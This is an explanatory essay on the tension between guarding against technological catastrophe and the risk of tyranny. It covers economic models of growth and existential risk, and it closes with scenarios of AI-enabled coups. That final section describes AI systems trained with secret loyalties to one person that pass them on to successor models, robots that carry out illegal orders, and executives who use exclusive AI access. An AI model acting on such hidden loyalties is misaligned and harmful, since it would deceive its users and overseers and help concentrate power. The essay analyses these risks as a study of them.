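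Thiel accepts that the technologies are dangerous but thinks going without them is more dangerous. He objects to "one world or none", a slogan from a 1946 film about atomic energy, because it leaves only one acceptable answer. He says "Antichrist or Armageddon" describes the same choice but presents both options as bad, so people look for a third.

In lectures in 2025, Peter Thiel said that "the Antichrist is a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and gave as examples the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, according to Hot Air's *Peter Thiel's Take on the Antichrist Is Interesting* (2025). He also said that without the biblical context, people would never find a world state frightening enough to resist. Yet he objects to leaders who do much the same thing by using fear of the apocalypse to win support. Harici's *Five minutes to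 doomsday* cites an assessment in Fortune that Thiel's portraits of the Antichrist all resemble the people who want to regulate him. This resemblance is a reason to examine his argument closely, but it does not refute it.

Thiel says people should worry more about a world state than about Armageddon because hardly anyone worries about it. That neglect is a reason to study the risk of a world state, but it isn't evidence that a world state is more likely than Armageddon. His willingness to accept the risks of technological progress also depends partly on his modest expectations for AI, which he has compared in importance to the internet in the late 1990s. Someone who expects superintelligence soon could share his fear of world government and still think that pressing ahead is more dangerous.

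### Caplan: why earlier tyrannies ended

*The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) discusses the same danger without the theology. The totalitarian governments of the twentieth century killed over 100 million civilians, but according to Caplan, they needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. The main purpose of the brutality was to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of their rulers. A future regime that cared only about staying in power might therefore kill far fewer people.

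In extracts that he posted on Econlib (2005), an economics website, Caplan notes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years before it lost a war. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives. Caplan asks whether this was inherent in such regimes or a lucky accident.

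Caplan's answer centres on succession. A regime outlives its founder only if the next leaders are equally committed, so it would like to shield them from foreign ideas. But a country that shuts out foreign ideas falls behind freer rivals, which forces the regime to expose its future leaders to them. A world government would have no rivals, so it could isolate its future leaders without falling behind. Caplan concludes that the great political danger is movement towards world government, and the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the succession problem. An AI system that faithfully carried out a dead ruler's wishes would be one example, though Caplan does not give it.

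On Econlib (2008), he quotes his own estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, that is about 0.005% a year, or one in 20,000. He admits the figure is a guess, and it predates modern AI. He warns that exaggerated fears of doom could become the rationale for world government, but adds that he has never lost a night's sleep over this.

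### Tabarrok: liberty and progress as protection

Tabarrok sets aside the value of freedom and argues that liberty and rapid progress would themselves lower existential risk. He assumes that most dangerous inventions have antidotes. For example, a cheap vaccine, better protective masks or a genetically strengthened immune system could each defeat an engineered virus. If so, making many inventions at once helps. Suppose that ten inventions remain, including one weapon and its antidote. If people make them one at a time in random order, the antidote comes before the weapon half the time. If they make them in two random batches of five, the antidote comes before or with the weapon about 72% of the time.

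The calculation treats an antidote as effective from the day someone invents it, but people still have to manufacture and distribute it. Tabarrok has replied that relative cost is what matters. For example, a vaccine at $1 a dose might be enough against a virus that cost an attacker $5 per infection. But a virus that spreads by itself costs the attacker nothing after the first few infections, while the defenders have to pay for every dose.

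His case against a global surveillance state is stronger. A government charged with preventing catastrophe must first stay in power, whatever its intentions. It therefore has a motive to crush dissent, block harmless inventions that would enrich its opponents, and develop the most dangerous technologies for itself. Bostrom's panopticon would need powerful AI, and his world authority might keep nuclear weapons to deter states from breaking away.

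Tabarrok also distinguishes the power to prevent harm from the will to do so. Economists have criticised farm subsidies for centuries, but nearly every country still has them because the benefits go to a small and politically active group. He expects a world government to face the same pressures, with more layers of bureaucracy and less oversight.

### Testing the shared argument

The three versions differ, but together they suggest an argument with five premises:

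1. Protection against the most dangerous technologies has to cover the whole world.
2. It has to watch individuals as well as governments and large companies.
3. A government that gains the necessary powers will keep them permanently.
4. It will use them mainly to preserve its own rule, and not to keep people safe.
5. The added risk of tyranny is greater than the risk of catastrophe that the powers remove.

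The argument depends on all five, so moderate doubts about each add up. If each of the first four had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 24%.

**Must protection be global?** Fire codes protect a city even if its neighbours have none, whereas a virus released in one country can spread to all the others. But worldwide rules don't require a world state. Countries can sign a treaty on one technology and remain rivals in everything else, which preserves the outside competition that Caplan considers vital. Thiel doubts that power would stay divided. If people treat nuclear weapons or climate change as an absolute priority, he says, all the important decisions move to the top. He also complains that other countries' drug regulators defer to the FDA, but the FDA gained this influence without any world government or police.

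Whether guarding against catastrophe requires watching individuals depends on how much equipment the dangerous activity needs. After 1945, governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly by tracking uranium, whose main uses are bombs and electricity. Inspectors can check the fuel at a power station without knowing what customers do with the electricity. But the same AI chips can train a dangerous model, forecast the weather or edit a film, and nobody has found a technical method that would stop only the dangerous uses and keep the rest private.

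Critics of strict worldwide controls on computing power fear that whoever enforced them could monitor much of the economy and cripple any organisation by cutting off its chips. If such controls were introduced while democracies were already weakening, a government could use them to make its own rule permanent. Someone can share this fear and still support milder measures, either export limits or a requirement that cloud companies check who their customers are.

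Training the most capable models now takes huge data centres, so inspectors could monitor buildings instead of people, but that may not last. If the computing power needed to match today's models fell as fast as it did for GPT-2, about 700-fold in seven years, a training run that now takes 70,000 chips would take 100. To have the same effect, a rule that now covers a few companies would then have to cover many universities and small businesses.

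**Would the powers be permanent?** According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, a lasting totalitarian regime would first have to dominate much of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then eliminate foreign competition, resistance at home, and political and social change. An ordinary safety law is very far from this. Surveillance could also be temporary, ending once a vaccine or some other defence had removed the threat. But somebody would have to make the government give it up, and Tabarrok points out that Bostrom describes no mechanism for this. In a democracy, voters, courts and laws with expiry dates can end such powers. A world government would have these checks only if its founders had built them in and its rulers continued to obey them.

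**Would a state use the powers for safety?** A bad enough pandemic would kill rulers too, so even selfish rulers have a reason to prevent extinction. They have less reason to prevent a famine that spares them, or to shut down a weapons laboratory that keeps them in power.

Surveillance could also create the enemies it is supposed to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković describes a vicious circle in which growing surveillance moves a society towards totalitarianism, this radicalises more people, and the government responds with more surveillance. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. After seeing Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, she comes to despise humanity and later invites aliens to invade.

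A novel is not evidence of how often this happens. Also, on Bostrom's assumptions, even doubling the number of would-be attackers should not raise the risk by much. The effect could be larger if persecution radicalised people with rare skills, as it does in the novel.

**Is the tyranny a greater risk than the catastrophe?** The relevant comparison is between how much controls would change each risk. Suppose that controls cut the chance of extinction from 5% to 2% and raised the chance of permanent tyranny from 1% to 2%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the controls reduce existential risk by two percentage points. If they raised the chance of tyranny to 6% instead, they would increase existential risk by two points. Caplan's 5% can't show whether controls would reduce existential risk, because it is an overall probability and not the effect of any particular policy. People also disagree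 about whether the outcomes are equally bad, since a permanent tyranny might involve so much suffering that extinction would be better.

### Narrow rules, inaction and private power

Most safety regulation covers a particular activity rather than everything a person does. Aviation authorities certify aircraft, food inspectors visit kitchens, and a company that thinks a decision is unfair can go to court. A society would have to extend such rules many times to reach a world state or the monitoring of every keystroke that Thiel describes, and it could stop at any point along the way. The argument that guarding against catastrophe might end in tyranny is much more persuasive against a proposal that is already global, secret or hard to repeal.

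Leaving a technology unregulated can also lead to authoritarian control. Suppose governments did not regulate some dangerous branch of biology and an engineered virus killed ten million people. Frightened voters might accept mass surveillance within weeks, with little discussion of safeguards. This is the process Thiel himself describes, in which fear leads people to accept more control. It should be strongest just after a disaster, so preventing disasters also helps protect liberty.

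Caplan gives the opposite advice, that "moderation and inaction are underrated". He writes that few problems turned out to be as intolerable as people thought at the time, and that countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century frequently grew rich, while some that waged total war on it starved. Patience works well when a country can see that a policy is failing and change course, but it is a poor guide to a disaster that leaves no survivors to learn from it.

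Private companies could also threaten liberty. A company that controlled an AI system far ahead of all others might manipulate elections or dictate terms to governments, and its directors would not need anyone's vote. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while no actor can vastly out-think the rest. If so, this applies to companies as well as states. Thiel partly agrees. He has said he would find a future dominated by the next large language models, and so by a few players, uncomfortably centralised. Some regulation of private power may therefore be necessary to prevent the outcome he fears.

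### Proposals that try to avoid both dangers

Differential development would reduce the need for control, because a government that pays for vaccine factories does not have to watch anyone. But it works only if people can tell protective research from dangerous research in advance, and if a policy can affect one without the other. Work on making vaccines more cheaply may also make pathogens easier to produce. Bans can mainly restrict the wrong people. Tabarrok argues that if governments banned laser enrichment, a cheaper way to prepare uranium, companies such as GE and Hitachi that wanted it for power stations would obey, but North Korea would not. He prefers subsidies for useful technologies. Research tends to benefit people other than those who pay for it, so even a badly chosen project may do some good.

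Ćirković proposes improving foresight by mapping possible technologies, much as the "tech tree" in a strategy game shows which inventions lead to which. He compares this to how a car mechanic, without knowing every part in detail, understands how groups of parts work together and which ones tend to fail. The comparison is weak because mechanics learn from thousands of broken-down cars, and nobody has a similar record of ruined civilizations. An accurate map of ruinous inventions would also help anyone who wanted to build one of them.

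*Defensive acceleration*, or *d/acc*, is a version of differential development that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed in 2023. It favours defences that do not depend on a central authority, such as air filters that remove viruses from buildings and software that is hard to hack. These protect people without anyone having to decide who is dangerous. For d/acc to work, the defences must be affordable, people must adopt them, and they must withstand the worst attacks. The last condition fails for the easily made nuclear bombs that Bostrom imagines. Tabarrok suggests blast-resistant buildings and more widely scattered homes, but rebuilding the world's cities would take decades. Defence can also make war more likely, because a country with a near-perfect missile shield could strike first without fear of retaliation.

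Another approach is to place checks where dangerous work needs scarce equipment, and to design them so that they reveal little about individuals. Nielsen's encrypted screening of DNA orders is one example, but it would not catch a laboratory that could make its own DNA or order from a company that doesn't take part. For AI, Buterin has suggested that industrial-scale chips could run only if they received a new authorisation each week from several international bodies. Every chip would get the same authorisation, so these bodies could stop all of them in an emergency but could not single out one company or see what it was computing. This avoids much of the danger of abuse, but a shutdown would also affect hospitals and banks that used the chips, so the bodies might be reluctant to order one in time. The scheme also requires every major manufacturer to take part, and it doesn't cover chips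 already in use.

David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risk, thinks the debate confuses two kinds of progress. *Material progress* means more housing, energy and transport, and its effects are largely predictable. *Disruptive technology*, such as advanced AI or synthetic biology, changes the conditions under which people and states deal with one another. He argues from game theory that two countries that deal with each other repeatedly can learn to cooperate, because each sees how the other responds and expects to meet it again. But if a new weapon arrives before they have adjusted to the last one and changes what each can gain by cheating, neither can predict what the other will do, and their agreements may fail.

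Manheim would therefore remove obstacles to building almost everywhere, reserve extreme caution for a few fields, and have people decide collectively whether to create AI smarter than humans. This requires people to recognise disruptive technologies early, which is hard. In his own example, the car began as a better form of transport but also changed courtship, because it let young people get away from their neighbours. AI also belongs both among the technologies to encourage and among those to treat with extreme caution, because the same system might design cheaper houses and new pathogens. And a collective decision against building AI smarter than humans would have to bind the countries and companies that disagreed, so someone would still need the power to enforce it across borders.

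## Economic models: does moving faster raise the total risk?

The dangers of enforcing a worldwide slowdown are worth accepting only if slower progress makes humanity safer, and some economists doubt that it does. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that speeding up technology as a whole usually lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens, even if it temporarily raises the danger. Their argument is mathematical, so readers can see which assumptions the result depends on and how it changes without them.

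### Less time in danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the hazard rate as δ. The probability that humanity never suffers a catastrophe of its own making is

survival = exp(−∫ δ dt).

Cumulative risk is the integral of the hazard rate, or the area under its graph over time. If this area is finite, humanity has some chance of avoiding catastrophe forever. Any constant hazard, however small, gives an infinite area, which makes catastrophe certain eventually. The hazard must therefore fall towards zero, and fast enough to keep the area finite.

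In their first model, the hazard at any moment depends only on the level of technology, A. One level might combine a widespread ability to engineer pathogens with quick vaccine development, and δ(A) is the net danger of the whole package. Technology keeps rising and passes through each level once, so the risk can be added up level by level instead of year by year. The time spent around a level is the inverse of the speed there. If r(A) is the speed at which technology rises when it is at level A, then

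∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) / r(A) dA.

Speed appears only in the denominator, so going faster through any range of levels reduces the risk from that range and leaves the rest unchanged. Acceleration therefore cannot raise cumulative risk in this model, whatever the shape of δ(A). It may still look dangerous to people living through it, because they reach the riskier levels sooner and the hazard rate goes up, but they would have had to pass through those levels anyway.

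For example, suppose humanity has to get through a dangerous period with a hazard of 1% a year. If the period lasts 50 years, the chance of survival is about 61%. If technology moves twice as fast and the hazard stays at 1% a year, the period lasts 25 years and the chance rises to about 78%.

Permanent stagnation does worst in this model, because society stays at some positive hazard forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but people would face the nuclear standoffs and biological hazards of the past century again. If the century were repeated enough times, one of these dangers would presumably end in catastrophe.

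Some readers have wrongly taken this as an argument against any delay. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay for business executives, concludes that "pausing does not reduce danger when danger is already embedded". But at a hazard of 0.1% a year, a one-year pause adds about 0.1 percentage points of risk, which a modest amount of useful safety work during the year would offset.

Stagnation is also the worst option only over a very long time. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* pointed out that standing still might be better if the risk is low now and its future peak is very high. Suppose the risk today is 0.01% a year and the dangerous period ahead carries a total risk of 50%. A world that stood still would have a 90% chance of lasting another thousand years, and its total risk would take almost 7,000 years to reach 50%. Stopping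 would appeal to someone who cares mainly about the next few centuries, but not to someone who gives every future century equal weight, because a world that stands still is certain to be destroyed eventually.

### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Nothing so far shows that the hazard will ever fall. Carl Sagan, Toby Ord and others have suggested that humanity is in a *time of perils*, a temporary period in which it can destroy itself but has not yet made itself secure. The philosopher David Thorstad has objected that people mostly assert this without a strong defence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model is an attempt to defend the idea using economics.

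An imaginary planner chooses a number x between 0 and 1, the share of potential output that people actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, for instance by banning a profitable but risky production process or by paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall scale. The exponent α is positive, so better technology makes the world more dangerous if policy stays the same. The exponent β measures how strongly a sacrifice of consumption reduces the hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than both α and 1, and in their simulation α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling the level of technology then doubles the hazard if x doesn't change. But a society could keep its consumption at the old level and spend the whole gain on safety. In that case x would halve, and the hazard would fall to half of what it was (2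 × ¼).

Whether the planner does this depends on a third number, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1 (log utility), a 1% rise in consumption is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. If γ is above 1, a 1% rise is worth less to richer people, and there is a limit to how good consumption can make life. For example, with γ at 1.5, making everyone four times as rich halves the value of a 1% rise. The value of staying alive does not fall in the same way, so richer people will give up a larger share of their income to stay alive.

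The best policy sets x so that the benefit of consuming 1% more equals the harm done by the extra risk. While people are poor, the planner gives up no consumption, and the hazard rises along with technology. Later the planner gives up more and more, and the hazard falls. Economists call this pattern a *Kuznets curve*, and have used the same reasoning to explain why pollution may first rise and then fall as countries grow. If γ is above 1, the hazard falls fast enough for the total area to be finite. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain.

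Trammell and Aschenbrenner start their simulation in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They set γ at 1.5, growth at 2% a year and today's hazard at 0.1% a year. The hazard peaks around 2049, and humanity's chance of survival from today is about 65%. A sudden ten-year jump in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Acceleration helps partly by shortening the dangerous period. The prospect of faster growth can also lead the planner to spend more on safety now, because a richer future is more worth protecting.

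These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. The authors chose α, β and δ̄ partly to match a published guess about today's hazard and partly to make the graph clear.

Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model, in which consumption created the danger. According to a *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils, but objects that the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the current model avoids this criticism because its hazard depends directly on the level of technology.

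That answers the objection as stated, but the new formula relies on another optimistic assumption, that β is at least as large as α. If β were smaller, technology would add danger faster than any sacrifice could remove it, and catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero. The paper rules this case out because speed would make no difference if catastrophe were unavoidable, but it has no measurement showing that the assumption holds in the real world.

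### When each discovery is a gamble

The change of variables works because the risk per year depends on the level of technology, not on how fast it advances. Risk may instead come from developing something new, as with Bostrom's urn of inventions. Suppose humanity will make ten dangerous discoveries, each with a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe. Its chance of surviving all ten is 60%, whether they take ten years or a hundred. If doubling the pace leaves less time for precautions and raises the risk of each discovery to 10%, the chance of survival falls to 35%.

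The real world may well contain both kinds of risk. The table combines the two examples.

| Speed of progress | Survives a 1% yearly hazard | Survives ten discoveries, if the risk of each is proportional to speed | Survives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the present speed | 37% | 78% | 29% |
| Present speed | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| Twice the present speed | 78% | 35% | 27% |

With these numbers, the present speed is close to the safest one, and both speeding up and slowing down raise the total risk. But the safest speed depends heavily on the risk per discovery and the yearly hazard, and nobody has measured either. If each discovery carried a risk of 1% instead of 5%, the safest speed would be a little over twice the present one. If the risk per discovery stayed at 5% but the yearly hazard were 0.1%, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the safest speed would be about a third of the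 present one.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner handle such cases by multiplying the hazard by the speed of development raised to a power, ζ (zeta). Without any policy response, acceleration lowers cumulative risk if ζ is below 1, has no effect if ζ is 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1. In the example where doubling the speed doubles the risk of each discovery, ζ is 2, because twice as many discoveries a year, each twice as risky, quadruple the yearly hazard.

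A planner who responds well to faster development spends more on safety, which can change this result. Acceleration then lowers risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the values from the simulation. According to the paper, this formula exaggerates the effect because it treats one safety measure as protecting against every experiment under way. That is reasonable for testing wastewater for new viruses, but not for protective equipment that each laboratory has to buy. The higher threshold also applies only after the planner has begun to sacrifice consumption, which happens around 2049 in the simulation, so the threshold for an acceleration today is still 1.

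### From "faster is safer" to a safest speed

The claim has changed between versions of the paper. In *Existential risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner (2020) used a model in which researchers work either on consumer goods or on safety, and found that, for moderate values of the inputs, risk rises and then falls. In an early 2024 version under the same title, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) replaced this with a direct choice between consumption and safety, and concluded that acceleration typically makes catastrophe less likely. The December 2024 version, whose equations appear above, limits the conclusion to acceleration that affects all sectors equally, and makes exceptions for extreme policy failures and for risk that comes directly from speed.

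In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) instead ask which rate of technological growth minimises risk. They conclude that it is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth both raises consumption and lowers risk, so a trade-off arises only above it. According to a passage quoted by 2PM, the safest rate can be finite if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, because faster growth then adds transition risk while it reduces state risk. The safest rate remains above zero as long as there is any state risk.

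This claim is more cautious than "faster is safer", and it does not settle whether a government should slow AI. To decide that, a government needs to know whether AI is already advancing faster than the safest rate, which it cannot work out from the model without a measurement of how the danger rises with speed.

### Safety work that needs calendar time

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give their own counterexample to the basic result. Suppose that the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a second factor, (1 + t)^−2, which shrinks over time regardless of how fast technology advances. This factor might represent treaties and habits of cooperation that take decades to develop. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, the hazard falls quickly, the cumulative risk is 2, and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving. If technology grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard falls so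 slowly that the cumulative risk is infinite. The chance of survival then drops to zero, because technology advances faster but the protection doesn't develop any sooner.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a single AI company. The company divides a growing supply of computing power among customers, research on more capable models, and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later model. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to go from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual work. Gan uses a 75% probability of losing control of AI during those months, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

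A 12-month pause at the start of this period lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, partly for the reason Trammell and Aschenbrenner give. The early model is not very dangerous to keep running, and by the end of the pause the company has much more computing power, so it crosses the more dangerous levels faster. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the company then spends a year with a far more dangerous model.

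How the company uses a pause matters more than the delay itself. If it puts the freed computing power into safety research, the probability of catastrophe falls by 21 to 68 percentage points, depending on which of ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works is used. A late pause can help more than an early one if safety research becomes much more productive once researchers have highly capable models to study. Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, and Gan describes the magnitudes in the scenario as judgments, not estimates.

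### Unequal speeds and bad policy

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic result holds only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. Suppose a new weapon is 20 years away, the defence against it is 30 years away, and the hazard is 2% a year in between. The risk over those ten years is about 18%. If all research goes twice as fast, the gap shrinks to five years and the risk falls to about 10%. If only the weapon research goes twice as fast, the weapon arrives after 10 years, the gap grows to 20 years, and the risk rises to 33%. AI is likely to speed up some things more than others, because bottlenecks hold back factories and clinical trials more than software.

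The authors accept this, and write that differential development may well reduce the risk from pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, gives an example of changing the direction of research without changing the speed of AI progress. A company moves computing power from its customers to safety research, mostly early on, and still reaches every new capability on the original date. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Customer services lose 11.5% of their value over 18 months.

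Good policy could also be missing. Suppose the planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model never gives up any consumption, so x stays at 1. If the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and grows by 2% a year, along with technology, catastrophe becomes more likely than not within about 135 years. If both grow by 4% a year, this takes about 84 years. Catastrophe is eventually certain in both cases, but faster progress brings it forward.

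The authors say that slowing technology would lower cumulative risk only if policy failed severely and for a long time. There are several reasons to expect such failures. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the economist and minister Andrew Leigh said that markets and governments are likely to spend too little on preventing extinction, because much of the benefit goes to future generations and each country can leave the cost to others. A commenter in an online discussion of the 2020 paper *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argues that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, no matter how rich they are.

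Companies can be caught in the same trap. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans across most intellectual work. If the market for AGI is large enough, the firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether this raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the market exceeds that size.

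Opponents of AI regulation can't draw much support from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's policy model, in which growth makes the world safer mainly by bringing severe regulation sooner. Someone who wants fast growth and permanently light regulation is assuming the case in which x stays at 1.

### If safety measures endanger freedom

In this model, the only downside of safety is lost consumption. A ban on risky research, a camera in every laboratory and a better air filter are all represented by a lower x. With the values from the simulation, x eventually shrinks by about 1.2% a year, so within a century the share of potential output that people consume would fall to less than a third of its earlier level. If much of that sacrifice took the form of bans, somebody would have to enforce them.

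The formula also leaves out the possibility that safety measures make a permanent tyranny more likely. A simple way to add this is a second term:

total hazard = δ̄ × A^α × x^β + λ × (1 − x).

λ (lambda) is the yearly risk of lock-in under the strictest possible safety measures. As technology advances, the first term stays small only if x falls towards zero, but then the second term rises towards λ. Even the best policy cannot keep the total below λ in the long run, so the Kuznets curve levels off above zero and growth alone no longer leads to safety. If λ is 0.1% a year, then once the total risk has settled at that level, humanity has about a 37% chance of avoiding both extinction and tyranny for a thousand years, and is certain to suffer one of them eventually.

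The conclusion is less bleak if λ can fall, for instance because society relies more on air filters and on inspections that are hard to abuse. Survival then depends on how quickly the risk of lock-in falls, which depends more on institutions than on wealth.

The danger might also arise only once, when a government first builds the tools of control. If this step carries a 10% chance of permanent tyranny, the 65% chance of survival in the simulation falls to 58.5%. A ten-year leap in technology still helps a little, but that gain would disappear if moving faster raised the chance of tyranny from 10% to 11%.

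A global ban to slow AI down has the same problem, as the AI researcher Nora Belrose warns in a passage quoted in *muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. A fair comparison therefore has to count the risk of lock-in from the slowdown as well as from the strict regulation that faster growth would bring forward.

### How much risk is worth taking?

In the models described so far, the only goal is to make catastrophe less likely. But people also want what technology provides, and may accept some danger to get it. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much danger they should accept. In his simplest case, each year AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of extinction. Society can stop using AI at any time and keep the living standard it has reached.

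The best time to stop using AI depends on how much people value being alive compared with consuming more. Jones assumes that a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. Each further year of AI use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction, so it is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. Under log utility, this ratio rises by 1 each time consumption multiplies by about 2.7, which takes ten years. The ratio therefore reaches ten after 40 years, when society should stop. By then, people consume 55 times as much as at first, and the cumulative risk of extinction is about one in three.

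If γ is 2 instead of 1, people lose interest in extra consumption much sooner, and the ratio reaches ten after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the cumulative risk is about 4%. Because utility now has a ceiling, even unlimited wealth would not justify a single gamble with more than a 14% chance of extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) similarly finds that a planner tolerates very little existential risk if γ is above 1, and far more if it is 1 or lower.

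Accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for wealth seems absurd to many people, and they may reject log utility rather than take the gamble. The result also depends heavily on invented inputs. If the risk were 2% a year instead of 1%, society should never start, even under log utility. Jones's calculation also uses average consumption, but the people who bear the risk may not be the ones who gain.

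Jones finds that people should accept much greater risks if AI reduces mortality as well as increasing wealth, since the gain and the loss are then both measured in years of life. Bostrom pursues this idea in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), considering only people alive now, all of whom will die without superintelligence. He compares developing it to having risky surgery for a fatal illness.

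Suppose that an average person has 40 years left, and that superintelligence, if it goes well, would cure ageing and extend this to 1,400 years. Trying to build it would then raise that person's life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%. But this compares trying now with never trying. Most proposals to slow AI would delay the attempt, and the same reasoning favours speed much less when the alternative is delay. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so if the risk of catastrophe is 20%, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk below about 19.4%. The early pause in Gan's scenario reduced the risk by several times that 0.6-point difference. Bostrom himself often favours moving quickly until superintelligence is within reach and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

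The most serious objection is that Bostrom counts only people alive now. If future generations count equally, even a tiny reduction in extinction risk would justify a year's delay, because the delay would barely affect them and extinction would prevent them from ever living. Bostrom is open about this restriction, but parents who care about their unborn grandchildren may not accept it. He also assumes that a cure for ageing would reach everyone and that slower medical research would not find one.

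A very long life is a benefit only if it is worth living, and under a permanent tyranny it might not be. A cure for ageing could also help make a tyranny permanent, because a dictator who did not age would avoid the succession problem that Caplan described.

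## Scenario analysis: how fast AI progress could concentrate power

A dictator who did not age would still need other people to carry out his orders. Soldiers must be willing to fire, officials must pass on instructions, and workers must produce goods and pay the taxes that fund both. Any of these groups can refuse. Some researchers argue that AI that could replace these people would remove this check on rulers, and that rapid progress could remove it before anyone had built another.

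Nobody has observed fast AI progress concentrating power in this way, so the argument relies on scenarios, which are invented sequences of events that show how it could happen. A scenario can reveal a weakness in an institution, but not how likely anyone is to exploit it.

### Why rulers need other people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, presents the most detailed scenarios. In AXRP's *46* (2025), a podcast interview about the report, Davidson explains how coups work today, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Few soldiers want to fight their own colleagues, so each tries to join the side that looks likely to win. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that the army is behind them. If nobody contradicts them, a tenth of the army can prevail over a majority that preferred the old government. In mature democracies,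 soldiers' expectations protect the government instead, because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be too.

An elected leader can also take power gradually, as in Venezuela, by filling the courts and the legislature with supporters. The leader needs many helpers and has to give them a reason to go along, such as an ideology. Even after a successful coup, the rest of society can refuse to cooperate. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one after widespread discontent.

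AI could weaken each of these limits. A president who commanded obedient robots would not need to convince soldiers that he would win. A strike would achieve little if AI systems could do the strikers' jobs, and secret police could use AI to watch a whole population without the large staff they used to need. Davidson suggests that automating 10% of the army would be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

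All of this assumes AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, including robots that can do a soldier's job. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. That would make robots cheaper than soldiers, but to replace them, robots would also have to be as competent.

### Loyal systems, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

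Forethought identifies three risk factors, two of which concern the "loyalty" of AI systems. Loyalty here means only that a system reliably acts for one person or small group, even against the law or the interests of its other users.

In cases of *singular loyalty*, AI systems are openly loyal to one person. In one scenario, an international crisis leads a country to buy robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both him and the law but don't specify which takes priority, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. The leader's steps are hard to resist because he can give an official reason for each one. Davidson thinks the US Constitution is clearly meant to make the armed forces loyal to it and not to the president, but he is not confident that its text would rule out such an army.

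An AI system with a *secret loyalty* appears to serve one institution while working for someone else, as a spy does. Suppose the head of an AI company replaces its researchers with obedient AI systems and orders them to build a secret loyalty to him or her into the next generation. That generation builds the same loyalty into its successors, and eventually the armed forces buy weapons whose software serves the head of the company. Arms manufacturers don't stage coups today, partly because soldiers operate the weapons and partly because several companies would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons from a single dominant developer would remove both obstacles.

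Someone could also find the hidden loyalty years later by testing a stored copy of the system with better methods, and training leaves records that an employee might read. Davidson expects armed forces to use hundreds of specialised systems rather than copies of one general model, so the plotters would need hidden control over all of them while contractors and military security staff inspected them. He thinks this may be impossible.

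*Exclusive access* means that a few people can use AI that is far better than anyone else's at weapons design, hacking, persuasion or political strategy. If everyone had such systems, rival groups could check one another. But a company's executives might restrict its best model to themselves for security reasons, and once AI did the research, they would no longer have to share the model with human researchers. They could then use it to insert secret loyalties into AI systems, or to work out how to get openly loyal systems into government.

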